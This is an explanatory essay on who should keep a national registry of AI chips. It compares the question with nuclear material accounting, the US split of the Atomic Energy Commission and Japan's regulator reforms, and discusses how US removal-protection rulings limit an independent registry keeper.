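# Who should keep a national compute registry: independence from AI promotion and legal power to compel and inspect

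## What a compute registry records and why its keeper matters

A compute registry is a government record of who holds advanced AI chips, how many they hold, where the chips are, and how they change hands. "Compute" means the computing power used to train and run AI models. Some proponents want governments to know which companies could train the most powerful models, some want to catch chips smuggled past export controls, and the most ambitious want countries to be able to check one another's compliance with a treaty on AI. No government is known to keep a complete registry, but export control offices, energy agencies and industry ministries in several countries collect some of this information, mostly for other purposes.

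Researchers have given much more thought to what a registry should contain than to who should keep it. The ministry that knows the most about AI chips is often also responsible for attracting more of them, which gives others some reason to doubt its count. Nuclear regulators faced the same problem decades ago, and most of the useful experience comes from them.

### Chips, clusters and operators

An AI chip is a processor for training or running AI models. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) use the term only for high-end chips of the kind used in data centers, which excludes those in phones and game consoles. Training a leading model takes thousands of AI chips, linked into a cluster so that they can work on one task. A cluster can span several sites, but its chips are mostly close together because communicating over distance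 reduces efficiency.

A registry needs a sharper line than that, because owners have to know whether they must register. The most precise one comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) draws the line at the capacity of 16 H100s, Nvidia data center chips commonly used as a yardstick. Chips count together if they are in one place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or run a job jointly. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would cross the line by accident. That many chips would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which the draft agreement starts to monitor training, and about two years to reach 10^24,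 where it bans training.

A low threshold makes a registry harder to enforce because small sites are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think authorities could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect real difficulty. A registry of giant data centers could therefore rely largely on satellite images and electricity bills, while one that covers sites with as few as 16 chips depends on owners coming forward and on what the keeper can do to those who don't.

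The operator is the company or institution that runs the data center. It may not own the chips, and it often doesn't use them. Sastry and colleagues point out that most AI development happens on rented chips that customers reach remotely. The owner, operator and user of a chip can therefore be three different parties, and a registry needs a rule about which of them has to report.

### What goes into the record

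One place to start counting chips is the factory, as Sastry and colleagues propose. Chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a ledger, and auditors would check it for missing chips and work out who was liable. This is more practical than for most goods because so few factories can make the chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a figure of fewer than two dozen facilities in 2023 for chips below 14 nanometers. An unregistered factory making "ghost chips" near the state of the art would be very hard to build.

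Scher and colleagues propose an agreement under which each government would submit a register of its clusters within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, the connections between them, and any serial numbers, and the government would update it at least every 90 days. Any planned transfer would need 14 days' notice and the approval of an international technical body. The register would count broken chips as working until somebody had supervised their destruction and filed a certificate. Without this rule, the easiest way to take working chips off the register would be to report them as scrapped.

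A registry that combined the two approaches would record each chip's serial number, type, owner, operator and site, the date and parties of each transfer, and whether the chip was lost, stolen or scrapped.

The serial number is the least settled item. Sastry and colleagues leave open how to attach an identifier cheaply without harming the chip. One candidate is a "physically unclonable function", which uses tiny manufacturing differences in the chip as a fingerprint, but Ansari notes that its security and feasibility still need work. Printed labels are available today, but anyone with simple tools can move them.

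### The balance

The arithmetic of a registry is the arithmetic of a warehouse:

expected stock = opening stock + receipts − shipments − losses and scrap

An inspector then counts what is actually there. Suppose a data center opens the quarter with 10,000 H100s on the register.

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 10,000 |
| Receipts | +2,400 |
| Shipments to other sites | −1,500 |
| Recorded losses and scrap | −75 |
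| Expected stock | 10,825 |
| Physical count | 10,705 |
| Discrepancy | 120 |

The gap of 120 H100s is about 1 percent of the stock, so a busy manager might ignore it. But at the 2025 prices that Scher and colleagues give, that hardware is worth about $3.75 million, and it is seven and a half times their threshold for a cluster. On their assumptions about training speed, it would reach the banned level of 10^24 operations in a little over three months.

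Serial numbers identify which chips are missing. Perhaps 96 of them appear in another site's receipts because the sender forgot to log a shipment. The other 24 appear nowhere, and that number is still above the threshold. Serial numbers also reveal whether somebody filled the empty slots with older chips before the count, which would make the total correct.

Chips are easier to account for than uranium in one respect, because they come in whole units and every missing one has a cause that someone could in principle find. Nuclear plants handle powders, gases and solutions, so a discrepancy between their recorded and measured stock may be only measurement error.

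But the balance cannot show that a chip is missing if the chip was never registered. After the subtraction, the keeper still has to decide whether to believe the story about the forgotten shipment, whether to visit the other site, and whom to tell about the 24.

### What the proposals leave out

The main proposals give little detail about who would make these high-stakes decisions. Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024, when a US executive order (revoked in January 2025) still required companies to report large clusters to the federal government. They assign the registry to "policymakers", a term they deliberately use for almost any authority, including governments, company executives and standards bodies. They are more specific about the risks. A regulator that collected figures on large-scale compute use would be a prime target for commercial and foreign spies, and even one employee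 leaving it for a competing firm could do serious damage. Before anyone builds a chip registry, they also want to know how corrupt or oppressive officials might misuse it.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues places the duty to register on "Parties", meaning governments, and has "domestic authorities" search for chips. These authorities could require reports by law, check distributors' sales records, interview technicians and send in the police where they suspect concealment. As a precedent for binding private companies to a treaty, the draft cites the US law that put the Chemical Weapons Convention into effect, along with the regulations of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. Scher and colleagues recognize that a country might deliberately sabotage its own search. Their remedies come from outside the country, through intelligence gathering and "challenge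 inspections" that other parties can demand.

Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and classes the chip registry as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering effort but no fundamental research. The entry compares a registry to nuclear material accountancy but does not discuss who would do the accounting. Ansari notes elsewhere that the compute rules of the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that companies report about themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. A registry that simply files operators' reports would have the same weakness. Physical inspection would address it, and Ansari rates inspection as deployable today, though labor-intensive, so on these ratings the hard part of a registry is institutional.

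Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, comes closest to nuclear practice. She describes what 24 International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tools would look like if adapted for AI. One is the physical inventory listing, an itemized account of all the nuclear material at a facility. Her equivalent is a hardware inventory report, in which a developer or data center operator would list chips, host processors, memory, storage, networking gear, and cooling systems, and send the list in confidence to a central international body. She rates its feasibility as low because no such body exists with the power to demand reports.

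That rating seems too pessimistic, because the analogy leaves out a step. Under nuclear agreements, operators send their figures to a national authority, which checks them and passes them on. A national parliament could already require hardware inventory reports without an international body. The obstacle Krawec identifies affects only the international half of the scheme.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts with domestic regulation. Auditors of the largest data centers would receive anonymized usage reports, and regulators might later inspect the sites and compare what they found with the reports. He would place an International AI Agency above the national regulators, so the body that monitors compliance and checks those regulators would also promote AI research and share its benefits.

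### How the nuclear system divides the work

The division of labor in nuclear accounting comes from INFCIRC/153, an IAEA document that serves as a template for agreements with countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under these agreements, countries accept safeguards, the checks by which the IAEA verifies that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) reproduces the template's main clauses.

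Paragraph 7 requires the state to set up and maintain a system of accounting and control for all nuclear material under the agreement. The IAEA verifies the system's findings, including through independent measurements and observations, and takes account of the system's technical effectiveness. Under paragraph 31, the IAEA must make full use of the national system and avoid needless duplication. Paragraph 32 lists what the system must provide for, including physical inventories, records of everything that enters or leaves each accounting zone, and a procedure for resolving differences between the amounts that shippers and receivers report, like the 96-chip difference in the example above.

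A nuclear operator knows more than it reports to the national authority, and the authority keeps more detail than it sends to IAEA headquarters in Vienna. A chip registry could copy this arrangement, and would probably have to, because companies guard their layouts closely. The accounts alone cannot reveal undeclared material, so the IAEA treats the search for it as a separate objective with its own tools, such as a wider range of information and access to more places.

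Under paragraph 81(b), one criterion the IAEA uses to decide how often and how intensively to inspect a facility is the effectiveness of the state's accounting system, including how far operators are functionally independent of it. A country whose operators in effect keep the national accounts can therefore expect more inspections. The clause covers only independence from operators, so a ministry that promotes nuclear power but doesn't run a reactor would satisfy it. The distinction is less clear where the state owns the reactors. IAEA guidance goes somewhat further and includes the powers and independence of the national authority among the factors the agency weighs when designing its approach to a country. If a compute treaty worked the same way, a government would have a self-interested reason to want a credible keeper, since it could earn lighter inspections.

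### Where the duty to separate comes from

The duty to take a country's nuclear accounts away from a promoter comes from nuclear safety law, not from these paragraphs. Article 8(2) of the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires effective separation between the functions of the regulatory body and those of any organization that promotes or uses nuclear energy. GSR Part 1, the IAEA's safety standard on the role of government, requires governments to ensure that the regulator is effectively independent in its safety decisions and functionally separate from bodies whose responsibilities or interests could unduly influence those decisions. The United States split its Atomic Energy Commission for much the same reason twenty years before the Convention.

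Both texts concern safety decisions, such as whether a reactor may run. Anyone who cites nuclear precedent to argue that a chip registry must sit outside the AI ministry therefore has to explain why counting chips requires the same independence as judging safety.

The IAEA's safeguards advice, which has no legal force, is that national law should designate an independent authority and give it legal powers and enough people and money. The *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Establishing and Maintaining State Safeguards Infrastructure* (2018) says the authority should be independent of the entities it controls, so a reactor operator cannot fill the role. The authority should also stand high enough in government to use its independence, which in a country with nuclear facilities might mean placing it under the prime minister's office or parliament. Countries with little or no nuclear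 activity may put it in a ministry of science, environment or health. One unnamed country in the guide moved its authority from the ministry of trade and energy to the ministry of environment because the former had ties to the nuclear industry. In another example, the authority's director general answers to parliament, and the government cannot dismiss them. The advice leans toward separating the authority from promoters but does not require it.

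The IAEA is firmer about powers. The authority must have jurisdiction over the whole territory and over every person and organization, public or private, that carries out regulated activities. It must be able to inspect, and to respond to violations in escalating steps, from a warning letter to fines, loss of a license, and criminal prosecution. Some cases require a warrant within a very short time so that international inspectors can enter. Regulations can also cover companies and universities that hold no nuclear material but do related research or manufacturing. National accounts should continue to include material that the IAEA has exempted, which is a useful precedent for keeping small chip holdings on a domestic register even if a treaty does not cover them.

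The IAEA also says it cannot vouch for the authority's effectiveness or independence unless the authority has a sufficient budget. That budget need not be large. In the IAEA's survey of five countries, each authority had between two and five operational staff on safeguards, who spent at most about 60 percent of their time on that work. One of these teams kept records of more than 21,000 batches of material. A country with a big AI industry would have far more chips than that to track, but the comparison suggests an office of dozens or hundreds of people rather than thousands.

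### Could a promoter keep an honest count?

The case against a promoter doesn't require anyone to falsify a figure. Officials whose success depends on the data centers they attract have little to gain from finding 24 missing chips, and something to lose if the finding annoys an investor. They can set the reporting threshold high, announce visits well in advance, or accept the first explanation they hear. Under a treaty that limited compute, they might also prefer a low national total. (At home the temptation could run the other way, toward counting announced capacity as if it were already running.)

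There is a reasonable case for letting a promotional ministry keep the registry. It already employs people who understand the hardware, knows who is building what, and can get companies to respond. A new agency would have to hire much of its expertise from those companies, which brings back the worry about staff moving between regulator and regulated. Counting chips also takes less judgment than ruling on safety. Experts can disagree for years about whether a reactor is safe enough, but a second team can check a count of 10,705 chips in a few days. The IAEA also complicates the case for strict separation. Its statute makes its principal objective "to accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy" to peace, health and prosperity, and governments still rely on its inspections. Belfield takes this double mandate as his model.

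The IAEA example is weaker than it first seems because the agency has no national industry to protect and its member governments watch one another. A ministry checking its own country's companies has no rival governments watching it.

The point about counting is stronger, but it applies only to the subtraction, not to decisions about which chips count, who is exempt, which sites to visit and when to close a discrepancy. An outside recount also works only at declared sites. A keeper that also promotes AI could probably maintain a respectable record of the largest data centers if it had good external auditors, since those sites are hard to hide anyway. Separating the registry from AI promotion would matter most for smaller sites, because recording them depends on the keeper's willingness to look for them.

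### Six questions for any keeper

The same questions apply to a nuclear authority and to any agency that might one day count chips.

1. Does the keeper answer to anyone whose job is to expand the industry? The organization chart is only part of this. An agency whose head a minister can dismiss at will may be separate on paper only.
2. Can it compel companies to report, with penalties for silence and for false returns?
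3. May its staff enter a private data center and count, even if the operator objects?
4. What falls outside its records? Small holdings are one candidate, and military computing, which a civilian registry would probably leave out, is another.
5. Who pays for it, and does it have enough people who can tell what they are looking at when a rack is open?
6. Does the law let it show its records to foreign inspectors, and in how much detail?

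## The United States splits its Atomic Energy Commission

For twenty years, one American agency both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run what was then a government monopoly, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private companies. The 1954 act gave the AEC both tasks, according to *History*, a page by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory work. AEC regulators therefore looked for rules that would protect the public without holding back the industry's growth. They had to guess at much of this because the industry had almost no operating record, and they worked for commissioners whose success depended partly on how many reactors were built.

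### The disputes that discredited it

In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at the AEC-funded Livermore laboratory, criticized the federal limits on radiation exposure. They calculated that if the whole population received the permitted dose, about 17,000 more Americans would get cancer each year. The AEC replied that actual releases from power plants were a tiny fraction of the limit. That was true, but it raised the question of why the limit was so high. In 1970 the commission began requiring plants to keep releases "as low as practicable", and a year later it proposed design targets at around one percent of the old limits.

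The dispute over emergency core cooling did more damage. If a reactor loses its cooling water, an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. Around the end of 1970, engineers in Idaho tested such a system on a small, electrically heated model. Steam pressure held the emergency water back, and most of it escaped through the same break that had drained the model. The AEC issued interim requirements, opponents of new plants challenged them, and the commission agreed to a national hearing. The sessions took up six months between January 1972 and July 1973. Under questioning, some of the AEC's own experts said they doubted that its requirements were strict enough, and in December 1973 the commission tightened them.

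The public learned of these doubts because a formal hearing let outsiders question the staff. A chip registry would have no equivalent hearing by default, so disagreements about whether to close a discrepancy or exempt a site would normally stay inside the office unless the law required someone to publish them.

The oil embargo of October 1973 gave Congress another reason to break up the AEC. It made energy research urgent, and the government's research programs were scattered among several agencies. The Senate committee that handled the bill wanted to bring them together as well as strengthen nuclear regulation, and the AEC's laboratories were the obvious core of a new research agency. Complaints about the AEC's conflict of interest might not have been enough by themselves to split it.

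President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Energy Research and Development Administration both opened on January 19, 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The development agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. In a blog post on the breakup, the NRC (2014) credited the separation with making oversight of the industry credible, though the agency was assessing its own work.

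### Where the nuclear accounts went

The nuclear material accounts did not go to the regulator after the split. They had begun as property records, because in the early years the government owned all the enriched uranium and plutonium in the country and lent it to laboratories and companies. The AEC therefore had a financial duty to know who had what. The NRC's *Material Control and Accounting* compares the arrangement to a bank account. After the split, the development agency and then the Energy Department took over the government's material, and the accounts seem to have gone with it. The NRC inherited regulatory functions but owned no material.

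Today it is called the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons, manages it. The ledger covers commercial and government material, with records going back to the 1940s, and NNSA describes it as the American state system of accounting and control, the national arrangement whose figures go to the IAEA. The work is divided as follows:

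| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Managing the database | NNSA |
| Paying for it | Energy Department and NRC, jointly |
| Reporting rules for private license holders | NRC |
| Reporting rules for the Energy Department's own sites | Energy Department |
| Overseeing private license holders' accounts | NRC |
| Reporting to the IAEA | NNSA, from the ledger |

The NRC's rules are in Title 10 of the federal regulations. Part 74 covers accounting for enriched uranium and plutonium inside the country, and Part 75 covers facilities under the American agreement with the IAEA. Companies report each transaction, the material balance and the physical inventory on separate forms, which carry the names of both the NRC and the Department of Energy. Together, these forms supply the main terms of the warehouse sum in the previous section.

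The ledger stayed in the department that promotes nuclear power, although NNSA, which keeps it, handles weapons and a different office promotes reactors. Both answer to the secretary of energy. The department also owns much of the material in the ledger, so it keeps accounts of its own holdings. In the past it was even less strict about who kept the ledger. Baird, Jacobsen and Pedigo, who described the system in *Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System (NMMSS)* (1987), worked for Martin Marietta Energy Systems, a contractor that ran nuclear plants for the department. NAC International, an Atlanta company, later operated the ledger for about ten years, until the department decided in 2007 to move it to headquarters.

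This arrangement is tolerable because the department doesn't control the whole process. The NRC writes the rules for private companies and can send inspectors to compare the material with the companies' records. To hide a loss at a private plant, someone at the department would have to alter a record that both the plant and the NRC could check. The protection is weaker at the department's weapons sites, which the NRC generally doesn't regulate. IAEA inspectors don't cover those sites either, because the United States accepts safeguards voluntarily and the inspectors can choose only from a list of eligible civilian facilities.

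A chip registry could copy this division. A department that already understood the hardware would host the database, and a separate inspectorate would write the reporting rules, visit sites and have full access to the records. This would partly address the concern about letting a department that promotes AI keep the registry, but only if the inspectorate is independent.

### How Congress insulated the regulator

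Congress gave the NRC five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. They serve staggered five-year terms, with one ending each year, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The president chooses the chair, but the statute allows the president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

A president cannot change the direction of a board-led agency by replacing one person. Staggered terms mean that each new president inherits some of the last one's appointees, and the party rule keeps a few members on the board who have reason to object. These safeguards depend on removal protection, a legal rule that limits the grounds for dismissal. Without it, a president can cut short any member's five-year term and end the party balance by firing all the members of one party.

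The NRC was still subject to politics, because presidents influenced its budget and Congress could summon its commissioners at any time. But until 2025, a commissioner who voted against the White House could expect to keep the job.

### The complaint that it became too cautious

Critics argue that the separation made regulators too cautious. Regulators take the blame for an accident, but not for a reactor that a company gave up on building. An agency with no stake in new plants will therefore tend to ask for more studies, which cost it little because it bills applicants for much of its staff time.

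President Trump adopted this argument in Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, on reforming the NRC. According to the order, 133 of the reactors authorized between 1954 and 1978 were completed, but only two of those authorized since had entered commercial operation. This comparison is weaker evidence against the NRC than it looks. The NRC opened in 1975, so the productive period includes its first years. Utilities then stopped ordering reactors as interest rates rose and electricity demand slowed. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large reactors, but utilities finished only two, so a lack of licenses did not stop the other twelve.

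That reply doesn't fully answer the criticism. Safety rules can raise the cost of a plant long before anyone applies for a license, and the NRC wrote its rules for large water-cooled reactors, so small or unconventional designs had more trouble with them. Congress accepted the point in 2024 and told the commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. The critics are probably right that the incentive exists, but they probably overstate how much of the industry's decline it explains.

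The incentive would matter less in a registry. Its keeper would grant no permissions, so an overcautious keeper could burden a data center with forms and visits but could not delay its construction for a decade. The incentive would matter more if operators needed the keeper's approval before switching on their chips.

### The White House takes control

In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit important rules to the White House for review and to follow the legal interpretations of the president and the attorney general. He also gave the White House budget director a role in adjusting how they spent their money. His May order gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor and told it to rewrite its regulations. The order aimed to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. In June he fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democrat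 and former chair, without citing any of the three statutory grounds for removal.

In a September 2026 letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) said the revision covered 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents, and asked whether anyone had assessed its cumulative effect on safety and independent oversight. The committee singled out a July proposal to drop the requirement that radiation doses be "as low as reasonably achievable". That requirement descends from the one the AEC adopted during the Gofman and Tamplin dispute.

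The NRC is also narrowing the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that Congress wrote into the Atomic Energy Act. A rule announced in November focuses the committee's reviews on novel designs and important safety questions, partly so that the NRC can meet the president's deadlines (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The committee's chair welcomed the change. In June, NRC chair Ho Nieh defended the agency's autonomy while arguing that growing demand for power requires faster licensing (Acharya, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*, 2026).

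Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the May order as directing the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. That is close to the job Congress took away from the regulators in 1974, and the president gave it back without moving any office into another department. Faster licensing need not be worse licensing, and some of the old rules may deserve to go.

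### What the Supreme Court decided

When Trump fired Hanson, the Supreme Court's 1935 decision in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* still appeared to forbid it. That decision upheld limits on the president's power to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Trump had already challenged the precedent in March 2025 by firing the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

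In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held that the FTC's removal protection violates the separation of powers, and it overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so officers who wield it on the president's behalf must be removable at will. He found that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, when it investigates companies and decides cases against them in-house, and when it sues in federal court for penalties.

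The Court declined to say where executive power ends, because the majority considered the FTC a clear case. It did not decide the status of judges on specialized courts such as the Tax Court, or address "inferior officers", who work under a superior below the president. The ruling did not abolish any agency. In earlier cases the Court had struck out the removal clause and left the rest of the statute in force, and Roberts indicated that this remains the usual remedy.

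The decision covers only the FTC, but lawyers extend it to the NRC because the agencies are so alike. The NRC's statute lists the same three grounds for removal, and the NRC also writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and fines companies. Scott Segal, an energy lawyer at the law firm Bracewell, says the NRC exercises precisely the functions the majority assigned to the president, and he expects early litigation (Bracewell, 2026). National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) treats NRC commissioners as already serving at the president's pleasure. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, listed the NRC among the commissions likely to become purely executive agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) more cautiously describes similar clauses elsewhere as on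 "precarious legal footing". It is hard to see how the NRC's clause could be successfully defended.

### Why the Federal Reserve was different

On the same day, the Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, could stay in office while she fought her dismissal in court. Trump had tried to fire the governor, Lisa Cook, in August 2025, citing allegations of mortgage fraud as cause. The Court's immediate reason was the narrow one that the statute entitled her to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, and she had received neither. The Court did not decide whether the allegations were true or serious enough to justify firing her.

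The majority also held that the governors' removal protection is constitutional, although the government had not disputed it. Roberts pointed out that the First Congress chartered a national bank in 1791 with directors outside presidential control, and that a later Congress did the same in 1816, because even a suspicion of political meddling could ruin confidence in the currency. He saw the Federal Reserve as continuing that tradition. He added that its design depends on the Fed both being and appearing independent, and that Congress does not control its budget.

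The argument about appearances would apply well to a compute registry, since a count is of little use if other countries think a minister could have changed it. But the Court did not create a general exception for institutions that need public trust. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) interprets the two decisions as suggesting that future exceptions may need a precedent from the founding era. It identifies the Federal Reserve as the only current exception for high-level executive officers.

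The closest founding-era counterpart to an official who counts chips is the Comptroller of the Treasury, an office from 1789 whose holder settled the public accounts. This precedent is little help to advocates of an independent registry, because the majority in *Slaughter* concludes that James Madison wanted the comptroller to serve a fixed term "unless sooner removed by the President".

### Independence or the power to compel

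Under *Slaughter*, Congress may still create independent agencies that exercise no executive power and only help it with its own work. The Court cites an earlier distinction between gathering information for legislators and going to court to enforce the law. A registry body that collected data operators submitted voluntarily and reported the totals to Congress could plausibly keep removal protection.

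It would also be a weak registry. If its staff fined a company for a false return or entered a data center over the owner's objection, they would be enforcing the law against a private party, which the Court treats as executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". Compulsory reporting without fines is harder to classify. *Humphrey's Executor* treated the FTC's reports for Congress as legislative help, but the majority in *Slaughter* describes investigative powers as quintessentially executive. A cautious drafter would assume that an American registry body can have either the power to compel and inspect or a head whom the president cannot fire, but not both.

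### Protections that remain

Other safeguards remain, and some may help an office that counts chips more than they would help a reactor regulator. The most useful is probably a duty to publish. The law could require the office to release, on a fixed date each quarter, the number of chips by type, the sites inspected, the exemptions granted and the discrepancies still open. A president could still fire the head over an unwelcome figure, as Trump fired the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025 after a weak jobs report. But the bureau published its next report on schedule, and outsiders who know the method and the earlier figures have a fair chance of noticing a sudden change. Some totals would have to stay secret, which limits this protection.

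Congressional audits would fill some of the gaps that publication leaves. The Government Accountability Office works for Congress, and its head serves a 15-year term. Because only Congress can remove that official, the Supreme Court held in 1986 that the official may not execute the laws, so the office could not fine an operator. It could recount a sample of sites alongside the registry's inspectors, compare the returns with sales records and report the differences to lawmakers. The registry's statute would need to give the office access to company filings and premises, or the first audit could turn into a dispute over trade secrets.

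A separate budget offers limited protection when an agency's head can decline the money. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Federal Reserve instead of annual appropriations. A year later the bureau's acting director, a Trump appointee, declined to request the next installment. A registry should therefore receive its money automatically, with a legal minimum reserved for inspections.

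Congress could require the registry's head to have experience in auditing or data center engineering, and the Senate could reject a nominee who lacked it. This would keep out an obvious crony but not protect an expert who later displeased the president from being fired. An inspector general, an internal watchdog who investigates waste and misconduct, could examine claims that managers had told staff to skip a site. But Trump fired about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

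The Congressional Research Service also suggests supermajority votes and quorums, the minimum number of members who must be present for a commission to act. When a nuclear regulator loses its quorum, companies stop getting licenses and press the president to fill the seats, but some companies would welcome a registry that could not act. A better rule would require a supermajority to exempt a site or write off missing chips, and let career staff collect reports and inspect sites even without a quorum.

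That in turn depends on how well the career staff are protected from being fired. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, notes that *Slaughter* does not directly address civil servants but makes it easier to argue that the president may remove them too. The law professor Gillian Metzger told the ABA Journal it was notable that the Court made no exception for civil service protections, though other precedents still support them. An inspector who reports 24 missing chips may eventually have to rely on those precedents to keep their job.

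## Japan and India: nuclear regulators placed under the promoters

Japan took nuclear regulation away from its industry ministry in 2012, eighteen months after three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi. It later also moved the nuclear material accounts to the new regulator, which the United States never did. India gave its nuclear regulator its own statute in December 2025, but the atomic energy establishment still chooses who runs it.

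### A safety agency inside the industry ministry

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) opened in 2001 as part of the energy agency in the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). The energy agency's job included getting reactors built. Officials routinely moved between the two agencies, so an inspector who was hard on a utility might next work for the people trying to help it. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission in the Cabinet Office reviewed NISA's work but could only give advice.

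In 2007 NISA asked Chubu Electric, which owns the Hamaoka nuclear plant, to arrange friendly questions from the audience at a public meeting about a new type of fuel. The company disclosed the request in 2011, after the Fukushima accident.

The Diet, Japan's parliament, set up its own commission to investigate the accident. Its ten members held 900 hours of hearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. The commission's July 2012 report, the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO). It also described the relationship between NISA and TEPCO as capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, and attributed this to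 the way the system was organized rather than to incompetent individuals.

NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power to the plant, but NISA did not make TEPCO fix the problem. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American regulators told plants to prepare for losing power and cooling. NISA learned of these measures but never passed them on to the utilities. The commission thought the accident might have been preventable if TEPCO had adopted them.

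Moving NISA out of METI would probably not have been enough if its staff had still relied on the utilities for analysis. The Nuclear Safety Commission was not part of METI, yet in the early 1990s it decided that plants need not prepare for a long loss of power and asked the utilities to write the justification.

### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

One purpose of the act that founded Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority is to resolve the problems that arise when a single organization both promotes and regulates nuclear energy (Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2012). The ruling Democratic Party had drafted a weaker body. *Easy Establishment of Japan's Nuclear Regulatory Agency Won't Be Permitted* (Sawada, 2012) reports that two opposition parties had it changed into an "Article 3 committee", a type of government board with strong independence. The authority sits under the Environment Ministry,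 but its chair and four commissioners exercise their powers independently.

The prime minister appoints the commissioners to five-year terms with the consent of both houses of the Diet. Taking a job with a nuclear company, for example, disqualifies a commissioner automatically. Otherwise, the prime minister can dismiss one only for incapacity, breach of duty or misconduct, and both houses must consent. The American commissioners never had protection this strong, because even before 2025 a president with cause to remove one did not need Congress's consent.

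The appointment rules were easier to get around. The first commissioners took office in September 2012 without the Diet's consent, under an exception for nuclear emergencies and parliamentary recesses. *Diet approves personnel proposal for NRA*, in the Communist Party's Japan Press Weekly (2013), reports that the Diet approved them only the following February. The act bars anyone who currently works for a nuclear company from serving as a commissioner. Eco-Business' *Rules for selecting members of new nuclear regulatory organization decided* reports that in July 2012 the government also excluded anyone who had worked for one in the previous three years. But this rule was not in the statute, and in 2014 a new government declined to apply it and appointed Satoru Tanaka, a nuclear engineer who had been a director of an industry association until 2012.

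The restriction on staff is tougher. Most of the NRA's first employees came from NISA, and many would have expected to go back to METI. A supplementary article of *Act No. 47 for Establishment of the Nuclear Regulation Authority* (Stimson Center translation, 2024) forbids transfers of both junior employees and senior officials from the NRA to any body that promotes nuclear energy. For the first five years, the government could make exceptions in "particularly unavoidable" cases, considering the employee's motivation and aptitude.

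The no-return rule removes one reason for NRA officials to please METI, but it doesn't stop METI officials from moving to the NRA. By 2022 former METI officials held the top posts in the NRA's secretariat. They could not return to the ministry, but they had spent their formative years there and knew its people. The rule may also deter ambitious officials from joining the NRA, because they could not go back. The act tried to compensate with better pay, training, and recruitment from universities and abroad.

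When investigating accidents, the NRA can demand reports, enter plants and company offices, question people, take samples and impound evidence. The fine for refusing is at most 300,000 yen, or about $2,000. Utilities have a stronger reason to cooperate, because they need the NRA's approval to run their reactors. An AI company that needed no permit from a chip registry might choose to pay a fine that small rather than let inspectors in.

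### Who counted Japan's plutonium

NISA did not keep the nuclear material accounts. According to an old description of the system by JAEA, the national nuclear research institute, Japan set up a safeguards division in its Science and Technology Agency in 1977. That agency had 17 inspectors of its own, who could visit any nuclear facility. It also designated 87 safety inspectors from METI's predecessor, who could carry out safeguards inspections only at commercial power plants. More than four in five inspectors therefore belonged to the ministry that promoted those plants.

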